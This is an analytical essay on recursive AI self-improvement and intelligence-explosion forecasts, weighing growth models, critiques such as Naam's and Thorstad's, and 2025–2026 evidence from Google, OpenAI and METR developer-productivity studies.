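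Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if software is the obstacle, human-level AI will arrive late, when computers are already far more powerful than it needs. Its owners could then run a huge number of copies immediately, making the intelligence explosion sudden. If the software is easy to develop, AI will arrive early and use all the hardware its developers can afford, so it can multiply only as fast as people build more computers. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect an explosion that was both late and smooth.

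AI has so far followed the early path, since the leading models come from the largest computers anyone can pay for, and progress has been gradual. Sandberg expected this path to leave little spare computing power for copies, but a deep learning model takes about three times as many operations per token to train as to run. If the computers that trained a model then run it for as long as training took, they can generate about three times as many tokens as it learned from.

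Suppose training a model takes 100 days and uses 10 trillion tokens. The same computers could then generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is enough to run about 350,000 copies of the model day and night, each at ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because computers generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Still, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem. A developer that trains a model good enough to do AI research will have many AI researchers at once, even if AI arrives early.

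### A growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = k × Iʳ

Here *I* is the ability of AI to design better AI, *t* is time, and *k* sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* describes how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1, so that ability at first grows by 10% a year. The solutions for three values of *r* are:

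- *r* = ½: I = (1 + 0.05t)²
- *r* = 1: I = e^(0.1t)
- *r* = 2: I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With *r* = ½, the rate falls to 5% a year after twenty years. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage rate stays constant. When *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next so much that ability becomes infinite on a definite date. In practice, some physical limit would slow growth before then.

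The essay *Why AI may not foom* reads Chalmers's proportionality thesis as a case of exponential growth. Others assumed faster growth. Chalmers quotes a 1996 article in which Yudkowsky supposed that AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, which also doubles the speed at which they work. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, adds up to four years. Nick Bostrom's 2014 model is similar. Thorstad (2022) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

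The first row of the table shows that the three curves differ by less than 1% after a year, so anyone grading these models today will find that a short record of steady progress fits all three.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the units. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who doubts that a runaway will happen, notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount. A company that sees its models gain the same number of points every year can't conclude that *r* is below 1 unless it knows how much improvement a point represents.

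### If every step is harder than the last

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer with a background in computing, made a popular argument that the feedback would weaken. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. In his original version, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right, because the AI could simply copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. The 70% was in fact a slip. A designer with twice the ability can handle twice the difficulty, which under Naam's assumption allows √2, or 1.41, times the intelligence. Naam seems to have divided by √2 instead of multiplying. The corrected post, Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, has the AI building a successor about 40%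 more intelligent than itself, which then builds one 19% more intelligent, and so on:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

The AI's descendants therefore never exceed twice its intelligence, or four times that of the human team. This argument is much better than the original, which requires a clever AI to produce something worse than a copy of itself.

It still depends on Naam's unstated assumption that each AI starts from nothing and gets the same amount of time and hardware. Suppose instead that each AI continues from where the last one stopped. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the team has raised the difficulty mastered by 3, from 1 to 4. An AI twice as able adds 6 in the same time, bringing the total to 10 and intelligence to √10, or 3.16. The next two generations reach 4.41 and 5.72. Intelligence grows more slowly than exponentially, but without limit. This version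 is more realistic, because software developers normally build on earlier work.

Gwern also objected to the assumption that hardware stays fixed. Even if each doubling of intelligence takes more computing power than the last, an AI that can get more computing power can still keep improving. He added that a small advantage can have large effects in a contest. A chess program rated 3358 should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, and would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This example doesn't show that an AI will keep making such gains.

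Thorstad, a philosopher, criticized the growth assumptions more thoroughly. He argued that rapid growth continuing until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly good evidence. Many things grow very fast for a while and then slow down. His example is a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well and predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

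Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Naam had used the chipmaker Intel as an example of self-improvement without an explosion. Its engineers use computers to design better computers, but the time chips took to double in power stayed about the same. Thorstad added that keeping up this pace took more and more researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became eighteen times less productive.

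These figures damage the argument less than they seem to, because an explosion is still possible if the supply of researchers grows faster than ideas become harder to find. If chips doubled in power every two years, they improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Since productivity fell eighteenfold over the same period, it was roughly proportional to *I* raised to the power −0.19. With a fixed number of researchers, *r* would be 0.81 and growth would slow down. But if the researchers were programs, and their number or speed rose in proportion to the power of the chips, *r* would be 1.81 and growth would accelerate.

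Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is therefore stronger. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When *p* is nine-tenths, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast, however large *s* becomes. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't build chip factories. An intelligence explosion is still possible, since AI might learn to manage with fewer experiments or take over the remaining tenth. But anyone who expects one within days has to explain how AI would overcome every such obstacle at once.

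### Nielsen and Legg in 2011

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, approached the subject with more caution. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), he divided the forecast into three events. *A* is human-level AI within 100 years, *B* is that AI rapidly making itself far more intelligent than people, and *C* is a complete transformation of the world. Because each event requires the one before, the probability of *C* is

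P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understood about brains or AI. He didn't try to work out the right numbers, but he thought a probability near 0 or 1 would require knowledge nobody had.

| | A | B, given A | C, given B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest reasonable range | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2% to 73% |
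| Moderate range | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1% to 51% |

He concluded that even a committed sceptic should take the possibility seriously, because a 1-in-500 chance of such a large event is not negligible.

The method's weakness is that its lower limit depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses. Nielsen's three steps are sensible, but the method doesn't require three. With a floor of 10% for each step, the lowest possible probability for the same forecast is one in ten if it is treated as a single step and one in a million if it is split into six.

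His estimate is easy to update because he kept the steps separate. After the progress of the past four years, 95% is a reasonable probability for human-level AI by 2111. Putting that into the moderate range gives 6% to 61%, which is still very wide because the evidence on *A* is little help in estimating *B*.

Legg was also careful in the 2011 interview in which he gave his dates. Asked how likely a human-level AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years, he gave no probabilities. He suspected that the people who had built the first system, and understood how it worked, would scale it well above human level before it began to improve itself. After that, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

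This described the next fifteen years better than Good's argument did. AI improved mostly because people bought more chips, collected more data and found better methods. Chalmers was right that developers would be able to extend machine learning, but people did that work, and increasing training compute a billionfold doesn't require a machine that improves itself. Legg expected people to keep doing this work until AI was well beyond the human level. AI has started to help before reaching that level, though people still direct the work.

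### AI that helps to build AI

In 2017 Walsh argued that being good at a task is different from being good at learning. A network that gets better at recognising speech doesn't improve the algorithm that trained it. He was right about the networks of the time, but language models can write programs, including the programs that train language models.

One early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025. It used a Gemini model to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the ones that worked. AlphaEvolve found a way to make a calculation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened total training time by 1%. So the feedback existed by then, but a 1% saving does very little to speed up the next improvement.

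By October 2026 AI was doing much more of the work at Google. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026) reports that Sergey Brin, whose forecast for driverless cars was about three years too early, said the company was starting recursive self-improvement. He said researchers and models were working together on the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads this work for Gemini, wrote that colleagues who improve the models after their main training used to ask him for chips and now asked to use more of Gemini 4 Argon, the newest model.

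That same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) gives some of the evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

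The bottleneck formula explains how AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project (an invented figure) and AI makes it five times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1.47 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people spend the time they save on checking the code, or if experiments have to wait for chips.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI now helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find mistakes. He did not say the process could run without people.

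The interview and the safety report may both be accurate, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI can contribute a lot while progress only keeps to its usual trend. The situation may also have changed in six weeks. But the report is better evidence because it refers to measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were versions that balanced speed and depth differently, not four generations of progress.

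Google had reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its research. Its safety framework calls for stronger precautions if the speedup is large, while a chief executive giving an interview wants the company to appear to be ahead of its rivals. A steadily rising index also does not answer Walsh's question about units.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's record shows something closer to acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models over several years, measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

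METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further halving of the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times as much training compute.

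This is the best public sign that AI development has sped up, but it doesn't show why. AI may have found better training methods or helped people find them. People may also have found them largely on their own, or OpenAI may have bought far more computing power or improved its data. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it treated the largest effect as still to come.

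A single increase in pace is also not an explosion, because one good discovery can make the loss fall quickly for a year before progress returns to its old rate. If *r* were above 1, the loss would fall faster still in 2027 and faster again in 2028, allowing for its minimum possible value. Ten months of data from one company are not enough to fit the growth equation.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

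Controlled studies avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who uses AI. Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 56% less time. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

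METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It recruited 16 developers who already knew their large open-source projects very well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The studies plausibly differ because an assistant is most useful on a short, self-contained task, and less useful to someone who has spent years on a project and has to explain it to the assistant. But the models in all three studies are now very old. METR repeated its experiment in late 2025, and developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included zero. By then, many developers refused to do some tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment, which probably made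 AI look less useful than it was.

METR's first study is also still relevant because experienced developers were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, even though they had just done the work. The progress of a whole laboratory is much harder to judge, so Brin's and Kavukcuoglu's impressions of it deserve less weight.

The experiments also measure how long programming takes, but the argument depends on how fast AI research goes. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) looked for a while like strong evidence that AI speeds up scientific research. It reported that researchers in a company laboratory discovered 44% more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

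A better experiment would give two similar teams of AI researchers the same chips and let only one of them use AI. After six months, the organisers could compare how much computing power each team needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Laboratories have strong reasons to want the answer, but also to avoid making half their researchers work without AI for that long.

### Feedback, speed and the starting point

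The claim that AI would help build better AI has come true. AI writes most of Google's production code, and AlphaEvolve shortened the training of the model it was built on. The early-2010s writers deserve credit for predicting this, since in 2010 no AI system could have contributed much to AI research. The proportionality thesis is a much stronger claim, and nobody has measured whether a model that is 10% better at designing AI produces a successor that is 10% better again.

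Feedback began before AI reached the human level, so it was wrong to expect it only then. The models of 2026 still misjudge positions in pictures and struggle with long, open-ended work, yet they already help develop their successors. This counts little against Chalmers, who noted that the process could in principle start with a less intelligent system and that the ability to program might be enough to drive it, though he wasn't sure such systems would exist. Muehlhauser and Salamon also said the process would start with skill in designing AI. The mistake is easier to make with Good's original argument, which begins with a machine that surpasses people at everything.

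The speed of the feedback is still largely untested. Google's steady index is evidence against a fast explosion in 2026, when people were still involved in most code changes. It is weak evidence about a lab where AI does all the research, because removing the last human step could remove the main bottleneck. Under the formula that limits the gain to tenfold when people do a tenth of the work, the limit disappears when they do none of it.

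The company Gladstone AI interviewed researchers for a report in October 2026. Most worked at firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and according to 凤凰网, most expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. That forecast will be hard to grade in October 2027 unless somebody first defines "begin", since Brin thinks Google has already started. Chalmers's own forecast is more likely to prove wrong. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and it may well arrive in the almost fourteen years that remain. His claim about what happens afterwards allows decades for each step, so Yudkowsky's version could prove false long before his does.
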